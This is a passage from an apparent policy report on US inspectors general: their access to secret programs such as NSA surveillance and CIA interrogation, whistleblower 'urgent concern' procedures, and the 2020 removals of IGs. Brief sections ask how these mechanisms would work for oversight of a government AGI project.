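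Their objections led to a confrontation in March 2004, when the White House renewed the program without the Justice Department's approval. Several senior Justice Department and FBI officials considered resigning before Bush agreed to modify the program. The Justice Department's IG concluded that the department could not adequately review the program's legality at the start because access was too restricted. An IG with early access might not have spotted Yoo's legal errors, but could have noticed that one person was doing work that normally required several.

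Secrecy also made the program harder to use. Many CIA officials told their IG that too few working-level staff had access to it. The CIA had not tracked how the information contributed to its operations, and the IG could not independently determine whether the program had been useful to the agency.

Several of the people who knew most about the program's origins declined interviews or did not respond: Ashcroft, Yoo, former CIA director George Tenet, former White House chief of staff Andrew Card and the Vice President's former counsel, David Addington. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote that the refusals "hampered" its inquiry into how the White House and the department had arrived at the first legal rationale. The NSA's IG asked the White House for records of its meetings about the program and had received no response when the review was issued.

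An IG would still face some of these obstacles. The DoD IG can now subpoena former officials, which would have helped when former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz declined its request for an interview. But it cannot subpoena serving officials. In December 2025, the DoD IG reported that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had declined an interview for its review of his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes, and had sent a written statement instead.

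The joint review also gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that a distant prospect of an audit has some influence. Gonzales said that one benefit of having the Attorney General approve the program was that it would help if Congress or an IG later reviewed it. White House lawyers were therefore considering the possibility of an IG review even while the White House was keeping IGs out, though this did not prevent their legal review from being poor.

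### CIA detention and interrogation

The CIA's IG got into the agency's detention and interrogation program sooner, largely because a senior manager told him about it. The CIA was holding al-Qaeda suspects in secret prisons abroad, and in August 2002 its interrogators waterboarded one of them, Abu Zubaydah. That November the head of the agency's operations directorate told the IG, John Helgerson, about the program and the death of a detainee. In January 2003 the directorate head also passed on allegations that officers had used unauthorized methods on another prisoner. Some employees separately told the IG's office they were worried about human rights violations. Helgerson opened a review that January.

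His staff interviewed more than 100 people, collected over 38,000 pages of documents and watched the CIA's videotapes of interrogations. They found that 11 tapes were blank and that the recordings had a 21-hour gap, which included two waterboarding sessions. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so the IG's notes became one of the few independent accounts of their contents.

The CIA Office of the Inspector General's *Special Review Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) covered the two years to October 2003. It described apparently unauthorized mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and excessive waterboarding, as well as a detainee who died after four days of brutal interrogation. Inspector General John Helgerson thought the program had produced useful intelligence, but he found it hard to measure whether particular techniques had obtained anything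 that other methods would not have.

The review had some effect, though less than its findings might suggest. Tenet suspended the harsh techniques in June 2004, about a month after Helgerson finished. The review was probably not the only cause, because Justice Department lawyers were also reconsidering their legal advice. The CIA resumed using some of the techniques later that year. In 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions approving them, which cited the IG's review for facts about how the program worked.

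Few people outside the CIA could press for more. A letter released by the CIA (2004) shows that the IG's office sent the review to Brent Scowcroft, chairman of the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, at his request, ten days after finishing it. The board was better informed than in the surveillance case, where its members had no access to the program and did not receive the NSA IG's compliance reports. But until September 2006 the CIA generally discussed the interrogation program only with the leaders of the intelligence committees. The public saw a substantial part of the review in August 2009, after a lawsuit. Attorney General Eric Holder then ordered a new inquiry into possible crimes by interrogators, which ended in 2012 without charges.

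Hayden, who had argued for letting the NSA's IG into the surveillance program, was the CIA's director by 2007. That year he asked one of his advisers, Robert Deitz, to look into the office of the CIA's IG, Helgerson, after some CIA officers complained that Helgerson's investigations were slow and unfair. Critics in Congress worried that the head of the agency was investigating the official responsible for its oversight.

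In early 2008 Hayden announced that Helgerson had accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office and an official to check the quality of its work. The changes seem reasonable, since investigators can treat people unfairly and someone should be able to look into it. But an inquiry run by the director's own adviser could make a future IG more cautious, even if Hayden did not intend that. A review by IGs from other agencies would have carried less of this risk.

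### Does "all records" mean all records?

An IG who has entered a program can still lose a legal dispute over access to its files. In 2015, the Justice Department and its IG disagreed over access to grand jury, wiretap and consumer credit information. Separate laws restrict the disclosure of each, but the IG argued that the Inspector General Act of 1978 gave IGs access to "all" records.

On July 20, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that officials could share the protected material for many, but not all, of the IG's reviews (Department of Justice, 2015). In its view, the 1978 Act's general right of access did not override the specific limits in the other laws. This argument was serious because courts often expect Congress to be clear when it wants a general law to displace a specific one, and because grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people who may never face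 charges.

Hans von Spakovsky and John-Michael Seibler argued in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* that the opinion circumvented the plain word "all". The IG's office made a more practical objection, that the department could now decide whether its own overseer got the information needed to oversee it, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Complains He's Curbed* (2015). Other IGs relied on the same section of the Act, and CIGIE also protested to Congress.

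Congress first tried to settle the matter through spending laws. The 2015 opinion held that one such provision was not clear enough to change the result. After Congress passed another for fiscal year 2016, *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), from the same office, concluded that the Department of Justice "may (and must)" disregard the three disclosure limits when the IG asked for material, but only until the fiscal year ended.

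The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 gave IGs under the 1978 Act a right to timely access to all their agency's records despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. An agency's lawyers can no longer find an implied exception in an old confidentiality statute. The Justice Department's IG gets grand jury material under the general rule, while other IGs need the Attorney General's approval.

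The Act did less to secure access to intelligence material. It allows express limits on access, such as the Secretary of Defense's power to withhold sensitive information from the DoD IG. The separate statutes for the CIA IG and the IC IG lack the new wording about overriding other laws. A lawyer who wanted to keep a file from either IG could try a version of the 2015 argument, though the IC IG could answer that secrecy alone is not a valid reason to refuse.

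It is also unclear how the Act applies to reading in. The rules for special access programs come mostly from executive orders and department policies, which cannot override a statute, so a program manager should not be able to turn away the DoD IG just because the IG is not on the access list. But the manager could concede the IG's right to the records and then take months to process each auditor's paperwork. And if the President personally controlled the list, as Bush did, White House lawyers might argue that the Constitution lets the President decide who sees national security secrets, even if a statute says otherwise. An IG would struggle to win that argument quickly.

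### Programs the inspector has never heard of

In both the surveillance and interrogation cases, the IGs depended on others to tell them about the programs. Hayden brought in the NSA's IG when he felt ready, a manager and some worried employees went to Helgerson, and the ODNI's IG had to rely on journalists. None of the IGs could have demanded the records earlier, because they did not know the programs existed.

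A stronger right of access would not have solved this. In 2008 Bush revised the main executive order on intelligence to require agency heads to give their IGs any information they needed for their duties. The ODNI's IG thought this change and better staffing would be enough to oversee closely held programs in the future, "assuming timely notification". That is a large assumption, because his own office had waited more than two years after reading about the program in the press.

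An IG would probably know that an AGI project existed, because the project would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity and a large staff, some of them well known in their field. It would be much easier to hide something within the project, such as a version of the model trained for a particular operation, or alarming test results that only a few people could see. An IG could have full access to the main project, certify in good faith that nobody had refused a request, and still not know about the part that mattered most.

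## What happens when an intelligence employee takes a complaint to an inspector general?

The CIA's IG learned about the agency's interrogations because people inside the agency came to him. Since 1998 the law has given intelligence employees a formal way to take a serious complaint, called an "urgent concern," to an IG, who then has it sent to Congress. Employees do not use the procedure often. Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee in *Statement for the Record* that the IC IG's office had received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years.

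### From the complaint to Congress

Under the U.S. Code, an urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse or breach of the law in how the government funds, administers or operates an intelligence activity. It can also be a false statement to Congress about such an activity, a deliberate withholding of important facts from Congress, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count.

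Anyone who works for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors can complain to the IC IG. Under section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, employees of the four defense intelligence agencies can also go to the DoD IG, or to their own agency's IG, who must pass the complaint to the DoD IG within seven days. CIA employees can go to the CIA IG, and FBI employees to the Justice Department's IG. The complaint must be in writing, but since December 2024 the IG has had to help the employee write it or, if that isn't feasible, write down what the employee says.

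The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Since the 2024 changes, this period starts when the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, rather than when the IG receives the complaint. The IG sends the decision and the complaint to the agency head, who has seven days to forward both to the intelligence committees and may add comments.

On a plain reading of the statutes, the agency head must forward a complaint even if the IG does not find it credible. The CIA IG originally sent the CIA Director only credible complaints, but in 2001 Congress amended the U.S. Code so that the IG sends them all. The other two statutes now have similar wording.

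Fourteen days can be too short to gather the evidence. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about how another intelligence agency had investigated employees of the Director of National Intelligence's office. He asked that agency's own IG for any related records, and the IG's office replied that it knew of none, although it had begun reviewing the same matter eight days earlier. Fox had to decide without being confident he had the evidence he needed. He gave this account while asking Congress for more powers, but it is consistent with his office's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which describes the office's lack of technical access to most records outside the Director's office. His staff often have to request those records, sometimes from the people they are investigating.

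An agency head with a conflict of interest can return the complaint to the IG, who then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. The Intelligence Community IG's statute has no equivalent step, so a complaint about the Director still goes to Congress through the Director.

If the IG does not find a complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the intelligence committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the IG, then get and follow the agency head's directions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for giving these directions. It also bars courts from reviewing actions that an IG or agency head takes under the procedure. While waiting, the employee may tell the committees that they filed a complaint, and when, but may not describe it.

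The employee has no direct route to Congress if the IG finds the complaint credible but the agency head refuses to forward it, as happened in 2019.

### The Ukraine complaint

On July 25, 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to investigate Joe Biden, who was then seeking the Democratic nomination to run against Trump. On August 12 an intelligence employee complained to the IC IG, Michael Atkinson, that Trump was seeking foreign interference in the 2020 election. Atkinson took the full 14 days to review the complaint, then sent it on August 26 to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, and told him that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible.

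Maguire had until September 2 to forward it. Instead, his office asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether the law applied. OLC concluded that the law did not, and on September 24 it issued an unclassified version of its opinion, *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019).

The opinion depended on the definition of an urgent concern. At the time, the U.S. Code required the problem to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that a president's conversation with a foreign leader was diplomacy, and that the President was not a member of the intelligence community. In its view, Congress had created the procedure for complaints about the work of intelligence agencies, not for every serious matter an intelligence employee might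 hear about. If the complaint suggested a crime, it belonged with the Justice Department, which did receive it.

Atkinson argued that the Director's responsibilities included intelligence on foreign interference in elections, so a request for such interference related to those responsibilities. In October, nearly 70 IGs supported him in a letter sent through CIGIE, which asked the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw or change its opinion. They argued that the office had substituted its own judgment for the IG's, and warned that employees would be less willing to come forward if government lawyers could overrule the IG afterwards.

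The Office of Legal Counsel had a reasonable argument about the definition of "urgent concern." Although "relating to" is a broad phrase, Atkinson's reading would have brought a good deal of foreign policy within an intelligence IG's reach. The IGs had a stronger argument about who should decide. The law required the Director to forward what the IG sent and did not provide for a second review. However, it required the IG to determine only whether a complaint appeared credible, and did not specify whose view on urgency was final.

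Congress learned about the complaint because Atkinson told the intelligence committees on September 9 that it existed, without revealing what it alleged. After press reports and the start of an impeachment inquiry, the administration gave the committees the complaint on September 25, 44 days after the employee filed it. A declassified version became public the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he removed Atkinson that spring.

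Gabbard revived the dispute as Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) criticizes Atkinson for relying on second-hand information and on two witnesses it calls biased. The complainant had not heard the call, but the law required Atkinson to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House's record of the call later confirmed that Trump had asked for the investigation.

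### Who decides what is urgent?

Congress settled this question in March 2022, when it amended all three statutes to give the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. That December it also widened the definition. The problem can now concern any federal intelligence activity if it is a matter of national security, and it no longer has to fall within the Director's responsibility or involve classified information.

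The main text of section 416 still contains the old definition. When Congress reorganized the IG laws later in December 2022, it used a version from 2021, so the 2022 amendments appear only in a note below the section.

Under the 2022 amendment, the Office of Legal Counsel could not have overruled Atkinson on urgency, so Maguire would have lost his main reason for withholding the complaint. He could still have refused to forward it, and a court probably could not have forced him to. The President might also have claimed a constitutional right to withhold it. The definition of an urgent concern still requires an intelligence activity, so a different IG could agree with the Office of Legal Counsel that a diplomatic call does not qualify. The amendment therefore makes the choice of IG more important.

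### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 another complaint tested the employee's direct route to Congress. It concerned Gabbard, then the Director. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) quotes Fox's summary of the complaint's two allegations. The first was that distribution of a highly classified intelligence report was restricted "for political purposes". The second was that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes.

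Whistleblower Aid, which represents the complainant, says the complainant sent the IC IG a one-page complaint in mid-April and completed it with secret evidence on May 21. The IC IG's office counts its deadline from the later date. On June 4, the last day allowed by that count, the acting IC IG, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. Her office told the complainant on June 6. The same day, the complainant asked to contact the intelligence committees, and Johnson's counsel asked Gabbard's office for the necessary directions.

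On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. The new decision did not affect the complainant's right to go to Congress. The law requires an IG to tell the complainant about each action within three days, but Whistleblower Aid says its client did not hear of the decision until February 2026.

Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that Gabbard's office did not provide the directions in 2025, although the IC IG's office asked for them at least monthly. Fox took over from Johnson in October and raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She told him she had not known about it and would provide the directions as soon as practicable.

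The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026, and Fox wrote to the intelligence committees the same day. That week, more than eight months after May 21, he took the complaint to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee). They could read a heavily redacted copy but could not keep it or take notes.

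Fox blamed the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October and the change of IG, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. He also wrote that the intelligence report behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern case. The agency that produced it would ordinarily have given only an oral description, and only to the Gang of Eight.

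Gabbard said the accusation that she or her office had hidden the complaint was "a blatant lie." The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reports her saying that she had never possessed it and had first seen it when she reviewed it to provide guidance, about two weeks before her February 7 statement. If so, her office was working on the delivery before the newspaper report appeared.

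The secrecy explains why delivery needed care, but not why the office couldn't have arranged it the previous summer. The shutdown and the change of IG both happened about four months after the first request. Gabbard's lawyers may have failed to tell her about the requests, which would make the delay neglect rather than concealment, but Congress would have been just as uninformed.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that the law had required delivery within 21 days (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). He was presumably adding the IG's 14 days to the Director's seven. Gabbard's general counsel replied that the law set no deadline for security directions in these circumstances.

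The general counsel was right about the directions, but the law also requires the IG to send the Director a complaint that does not appear credible, and the Director to forward it within seven days. That supports Warner. However, the seven days start only when the Director receives the complaint from the IG, and it is unclear whether Johnson ever formally sent it. If she did not, her office shares responsibility for the delay.

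The office's independence was already a concern. On May 9, 2025, before the complainant had finished writing the complaint, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the office. Lynch (2025), a Democratic member of the House oversight committee, wrote that CIGIE had warned of "significant independence issues" because Kirk attended the IG's meetings but reported to Gabbard. Gabbard's press secretary said that Kirk had found evidence of politicization among the IG's staff. Whistleblower Aid includes Kirk's appointment in its chronology but does not claim that he affected the complaint.

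The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees rejected the complaint within days of its delivery. Senator Tom Cotton said he agreed with the earlier IG, Johnson, that it did not appear credible, although she had reached that conclusion about only one of the two allegations. Her successor, Fox, would not have considered the complaint urgent, but he respected her decision that it was and sent it to Congress. Another successor might have tried to reverse that decision, and the 2022 amendment does not specify whether that is allowed.

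Gabbard's general counsel said that showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight was enough. The complainant's lawyers disagreed, since the law lets an employee contact the intelligence committees themselves, and threatened to sue for directions on how to do so. They would have to overcome the ban on judicial review, perhaps by arguing that it covers an official's actions but not a failure to act.

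On February 24 Warner and Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, wrote that the complainant still had no directions. In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), they also complained that Gabbard's office had refused to show them the unredacted intelligence report, citing executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. An IG's sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent does not help Congress obtain the evidence behind them.

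Congress could address this delay by amending the law to set a deadline for security directions and let the IG issue them if the agency head misses it. Agency heads might object that an IG knows less about protecting their sources, but they could keep the IG from issuing the directions by answering on time.

### Protection against reprisal

An employee who uses the procedure risks their career. The U.S. Code does forbid officials from punishing intelligence employees for complaining to the IC IG, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. The IG also may not reveal the employee's identity without their consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation or is made to a Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute.

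The 2024 changes also protect employees who give an IG classified information they were not cleared to see. The law treats the disclosure as authorized if they follow the proper security procedures. They can still be punished for mishandling the material, for instance by taking it home.

These protections are hard to enforce. An employee who has gone through their own agency's process can ask the IC IG for an External Review Panel of IGs, which examines the alleged reprisal but can only recommend a remedy. Fox's office handled five such requests in the six months to March 2026. The employee can also report the reprisal as a new urgent concern, which will again go to Congress through the agency head.

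It is also unclear whether a criminal referral counts as a reprisal. In April 2026 Gabbard asked for the prosecution of an intelligence whistleblower. Warner (2026), in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, called the referral apparent retaliation but did not identify the whistleblower. Filing a complaint should not excuse a crime, and IGs must report possible crimes to the Attorney General. But many employees would fear prosecution more than losing a promotion, and a referral can frighten them even if prosecutors never bring charges.

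### Could an AGI project's staff use the procedure?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that managers of a government AGI project have hidden a failed safety test from Congress. If the company is working for the NSA on an intelligence program, the engineer can report this as an urgent concern to the IC IG, the DoD IG or the NSA's own IG. If the company is working for an Energy Department laboratory, the engineer can still complain to that department's IG, but might not be able to use the procedure that requires the complaint to reach Congress. That is because training an AI model is not obviously an intelligence activity.

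If an employee warned that a model was too dangerous to use, managers might also describe the warning as a difference of opinion about policy. Since 2022 the IG has had the final say within the executive branch on whether that description is correct. The IG would still have only 14 days to judge whether the warning was credible, and might need the project's own staff and computers to repeat the test.

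## What happened to inspectors general in 2020?

Michael Atkinson, the IC IG who told Congress about the Ukraine complaint, lost his post less than seven months later, when President Trump moved to fire him on April 3, 2020. By May 15, Trump had also moved to fire the State Department's IG, Steve Linick, and replaced the acting IGs at Defense and Transportation. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021) counts these four. Some lists add Christi Grimm, who was running the IG's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, but Trump only announced a nominee for the permanent post there, and Grimm stayed.

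| Official | Post | What Trump did | Immediate leave? | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | IC IG, Senate-confirmed | Gave notice of removal, April 3 | Yes | Thomas Monheim, an intelligence agency's general counsel |
| Glenn Fine | Acting DoD IG | Replaced him, April 6 | No | Sean O'Donnell, IG of the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Christi Grimm | Acting IG, Health and Human Services | Announced a nominee for the post, May 1 | No | Nobody |
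| Steve Linick | State Department IG, Senate-confirmed | Gave notice of removal, May 15 | Yes | Stephen Akard, a State Department official |
| Mitch Behm | Acting IG, Transportation | Replaced him, May 15 | No | Howard Elliott, head of an agency within the department |

### From April 3 to May 15

Late on a Friday, Trump wrote to the Senate intelligence committee about Atkinson. According to PBS's *Trump fires watchdog who handled Ukraine complaint*, he wrote that it was "vital" for him to have confidence in inspectors general, and that he no longer had confidence in Atkinson. He gave no other reason in the letter.

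The following Monday, Trump replaced Glenn Fine as acting DoD IG with O'Donnell, who also kept his existing job. Fine, who as the Justice Department's IG had once waited for permission to examine President Bush's surveillance program, had been acting DoD IG since January 2016 because neither President Obama nor Trump had managed to fill the post. On March 30, Michael Horowitz, the chair of CIGIE, had named him to lead a new committee of IGs that would oversee more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief. Only a serving IG could lead the committee, as Axios' *Pentagon watchdog sidelined by Trump resigns* (2020) explained, so Fine lost that position too. He went back to being the office's deputy and resigned on May 26.

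Also on April 6, a reporter asked Trump about a survey of more than 300 hospitals. Grimm's office had conducted the survey and found severe shortages of testing supplies and long waits for results. Trump replied that it was "just wrong", asked for the inspector general's name and asked whether politics had entered into it, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. He announced a nominee for the inspector general post on May 1.

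On May 15, another Friday, Trump told Congress he was removing Linick, the State Department's IG since 2013. Trump also replaced Behm at Transportation that day.

### How Trump displaced them

In 2020, the law required a President to give Congress written reasons 30 days before removing a Senate-confirmed IG. Trump said he was removing Atkinson and Linick because he had lost confidence in them. WSVN's *Trump fires State Dept. watchdog critical of admin moves* reported that he did not mention Linick by name. Loss of confidence is a thin reason, because it doesn't explain what the IG did to cause it. But a federal appeals court had accepted almost the same words in 2011, in a case brought by Gerald Walpin, an IG whom Obama had removed. The court held that they met the law's "minimal" requirement and that the President had no clear duty to say more.

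Trump also put Atkinson and Linick on paid leave immediately. The 30-day notice period was supposed to give Congress time to ask questions, and perhaps object, while the IG was still at work. With the IG on leave, it mostly determined when his pay ended. A bipartisan group of senators complained to Trump that leave had effectively removed Atkinson before the notice period ended, according to the Office of Senator Collins. But the court had already decided in Walpin's case that leave was not removal, and that the notice requirement gave an IG no right to keep working.

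During Linick's month on leave, the State Department ended his physical access and told him not to contact his former staff about official matters without permission. Shortly before congressional investigators were due to interview him, he texted his deputy to ask for a copy of a report on a leak inquiry concerning his own office. The department then cited the message as a breach of its instructions.

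Fine and Behm had even less protection because they were only acting IGs, although Fine had run one of the largest IG offices in the government for more than four years. Trump could replace them without giving Congress notice or a reason, and he did not need to put them on leave, since replacing them was enough to end their time in charge.

The law on vacancies also let Trump choose who would run an office after its IG left. His choice at Defense was already an IG, but Akard and Elliott kept their policy jobs in the departments they were now supposed to audit. Elliott headed the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, so he would have overseen any Transportation IG audit of his own agency's work on pipeline safety. The State Department promised that Akard would keep his two roles separate and step aside from cases where necessary. This might have resolved formal conflicts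 of interest, but an employee with a complaint about the Secretary would still have had to take it to an office run by one of the Secretary's subordinates. In 2022, Congress restricted whom a president could choose.

### The President's case and his precedents

The administration's best argument was that IGs are executive officers, and the President is responsible for all executive officers. An IG has investigators and subpoena power, and can damage careers. If no elected official could dismiss IGs, a bad one would be very hard to deal with. In letters released by the White House (2020), Pat Cipollone, the President's counsel, told Senator Chuck Grassley that the Constitution gave Trump the power to remove IGs, and that Congress had accepted this when it created the office. A House committee had written in 1977 that the President would be able to remove any IG "at any time".

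Cipollone went further and called the notice a courtesy. The Justice Department had advised in 1977, under President Carter, that requiring a President to explain such removals was unconstitutional, and President George H. W. Bush had taken a similar view in 1989. Cipollone's deputy, Michael Purpura, then told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Congress could not inquire into why Trump had removed Linick, because the decision belonged exclusively to the President. If this much broader claim were right, Congress would be entitled to one sentence about lost confidence and could not inquire further.

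Cipollone cited two earlier Presidents. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs on January 20, 1981, the day he took office. Senior members of both parties on the House committee responsible for the law objected that this could make the office political, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of those he had removed. Representative L. H. Fountain, who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, said afterwards that the removals had disrupted the IGs' offices, but had done "much more serious damage" by making IGs look like political appointees who leave with each administration. No incoming President repeated the mass removal until 2025.

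Reagan's action is a rather weak precedent for what Trump did in 2020. Reagan removed all the inspectors general before any of them had investigated his administration, so he could hardly have been punishing a particular inquiry. He also drew enough criticism that his successors avoided doing the same.

Obama's removal of Walpin, the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, is a much closer precedent. The corporation runs volunteer programs such as AmeriCorps. On June 11, 2009, Obama notified Congress of the removal, writing that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Walpin, and put him on leave immediately. Trump gave the same explanation and used the same kind of leave, and he could cite a court decision upholding both.

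Walpin's case is less helpful to Trump on motive. Walpin had recently investigated a charity founded by Kevin Johnson, an Obama supporter who had become mayor of Sacramento, and some members of Congress suspected retaliation then too. The Obama White House responded with specific complaints about Walpin's conduct, which Congress could examine whether or not they were fair. The case supports Trump's legal position, but it also suggests that lawmakers had reason to worry about the formula well before he used it.

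### Were the removals retaliation?

House committee chairs argued in an April 10 letter to Horowitz that Trump was attacking the independence of IGs across the government. By then he had acted against only Atkinson and Fine, though he had also criticized Grimm's office. Together, the later cases make the charge look stronger, but the evidence may vary greatly from case to case, so it is better to look at each person separately.

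The evidence of Trump's motive for firing Atkinson is unusually strong because Trump explained it when asked the next day. He said Atkinson had done "a terrible job" by taking "a fake report" to Congress, according to another transcript from The American Presidency Project. In June, Cipollone referred Grassley to Trump's public remarks, including those from that day, for why the President had lost confidence. The White House thus more or less adopted those remarks as its official reason.

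There is little doubt that Trump removed Atkinson for how he carried out a duty that Congress gave him. Trump complained that Atkinson had never come to see him and had not compared the complaint with the record of the call, and he might say that he was judging Atkinson's performance. But Atkinson only had to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, and the law did not require him to interview the President. Even Joseph Maguire, the acting Director who had withheld the complaint, had testified that Atkinson handled it "by the book", a phrase Horowitz repeated in Atkinson's defense.

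**Fine.** Trump said on April 7 that he was replacing IGs from "the Obama era" after "reports of bias". When a reporter told him that Fine was not necessarily connected to Obama, he suggested that Fine might be "from Clinton". FactCheck.org's *Trump’s Claims on IG, Wisconsin Election* notes that Fine became an IG under Clinton but served through both of George W. Bush's terms. He had worked under Trump for more than three years. James Mattis, Trump's first Secretary of Defense, praised Fine's integrity.

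The timing suggests that Trump wanted to keep Fine away from the pandemic money. He had left Fine in place for three years, then replaced him a week after the other IGs chose him for the committee. But Trump may have had other reasons, since he was nominating people for several IG posts that spring, including the one for Defense, and had quarrelled with Fine's office before. In 2019 he had told the acting Secretary of Defense to stop the IGs' public reports on the progress of American wars. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, writes that Fine told senior officials he had a legal duty to publish the reports and would continue. Retaliation, or at least a wish to avoid a tough auditor, seems likely, but Trump never gave either as his reason and no document has established his motive.

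Trump was clearly annoyed by Grimm's hospital survey, and he announced a nominee for inspector general less than four weeks after complaining about it. But the post was vacant, and a President is supposed to nominate someone when that happens. Grimm kept running the office and later became its Senate-confirmed IG. Her case is better evidence that Trump would publicly attack an IG's work than that he removed people for it.

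Trump said he removed Linick on the recommendation of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, so Pompeo's motive probably matters more than Trump's. Linick's office had two open inquiries that concerned Pompeo. One was about a 2019 emergency declaration that the administration had used to push through $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the other was about allegations that Pompeo and his wife had misused government resources.

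Pompeo denied retaliating and said he had not known about the inquiry into his use of resources. Linick said in a June 3 interview that he had told Brian Bulatao, the department's under secretary for management, and Deputy Secretary Stephen Biegun about it. His staff had also asked Pompeo's office for documents in late 2019. The source for this is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Excerpts from Joint Transcribed Interview* (2020), which Democrats selected to support their case. Linick had never discussed the inquiry with Pompeo, so Pompeo could have been unaware of it, but only if neither the two officials nor anyone in his office mentioned it to him. Pompeo did know about the arms inquiry, because he had refused an interview and sent written answers instead.

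Linick also described pressure over the arms inquiry. Bulatao and Marik String, the department's acting legal adviser, told him the inquiry concerned policy and was outside his jurisdiction. He answered that he was examining whether officials had followed the rules when carrying out the policy, and he continued the inquiry. Another time, Bulatao asked whether Linick planned to leave at the end of the administration, and seemed surprised to learn that IGs usually stay.

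The State Department had its own complaints about Linick, including one about his handling of a leak. In September 2019 someone leaked the contents of a draft report on political retaliation within the department, and a journalist attributed the information to people involved in the investigation. Bulatao said Linick had agreed to refer the leak to CIGIE but secretly gave it to Fine's office at Defense instead. Linick denied agreeing to this. He said CIGIE had told him it did not investigate whole offices, and he then asked the IGs at Labor and Veterans Affairs before Fine's office accepted. He said he had told Bulatao at the time.

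Fine's investigators examined the email accounts of 15 of Linick's employees, interviewed 14 of them and found no evidence that any had leaked the report. The letters from the White House include these findings. The investigators also found that Linick had sent password-protected drafts of the report to his personal Gmail account eight times, mostly while traveling, which his own office's rules prohibited. Bulatao fairly objected that Linick had talked to Fine about the report before the leak, which made Fine's office an awkward choice of investigator, and that Linick had then refused to hand over the findings.

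The Gmail discovery cannot explain the removal, because by the State Department's own account its leaders first saw the findings on June 2, more than two weeks after Trump acted. The dispute over who should investigate the leak came earlier and could have been a genuine reason, but it was a minor one for dismissing an IG after nearly seven years. Linick said he had invited Bulatao to file a complaint about him with CIGIE if Bulatao wanted CIGIE to investigate. The department did not ask CIGIE to look into Linick's conduct until June 8, when he was already on leave.

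Democrats stressed that Trump fired Linick eight days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the IG's office about progress on the arms inquiry, as did Nextgov's *Fired State Department IG cites 'bullying' from senior officials* (2020). The timing may be misleading. Linick had heard from someone else that Akard told staff he learned in April that he might become acting IG. If that is right, plans to replace Linick were under way before the committee asked on May 7. Both investigations of Pompeo began even earlier, so an early plan would not rule out retaliation.

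At a House hearing on September 16, Bulatao, String and a colleague defended the removal (Courthouse News Service, 2020), while Democrats accused Pompeo's aides of a cover-up (Roll Call, *Democrats accuse Pompeo allies of cover up over IG firing*, 2020). The evidence favors retaliation, although less decisively than in Atkinson's case. Pompeo, the subject of two inquiries, asked for the investigator's removal, and the reasons his department gave were weak or came too late.

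Much less is publicly known about Behm's replacement at Transportation. The confirmed IG had retired earlier in 2020, and Trump announced a nominee, Eric Soskin, on the day he replaced Behm. This looks partly like ordinary succession, but that doesn't explain why Behm could not have stayed until the Senate voted on Soskin, or why the temporary replacement had to be an official who worked for the Secretary. Some Democrats suspected a link with an inquiry into the Secretary, Elaine Chao, but the public evidence for this is mostly the timing.

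### What became of their work

Atkinson's removal could not undo the work that prompted it, but it could affect what his successors were willing to do. Linick said that other people in the IG community told him after his own removal that they were afraid, though he called this anecdotal and did not say how many had contacted him.

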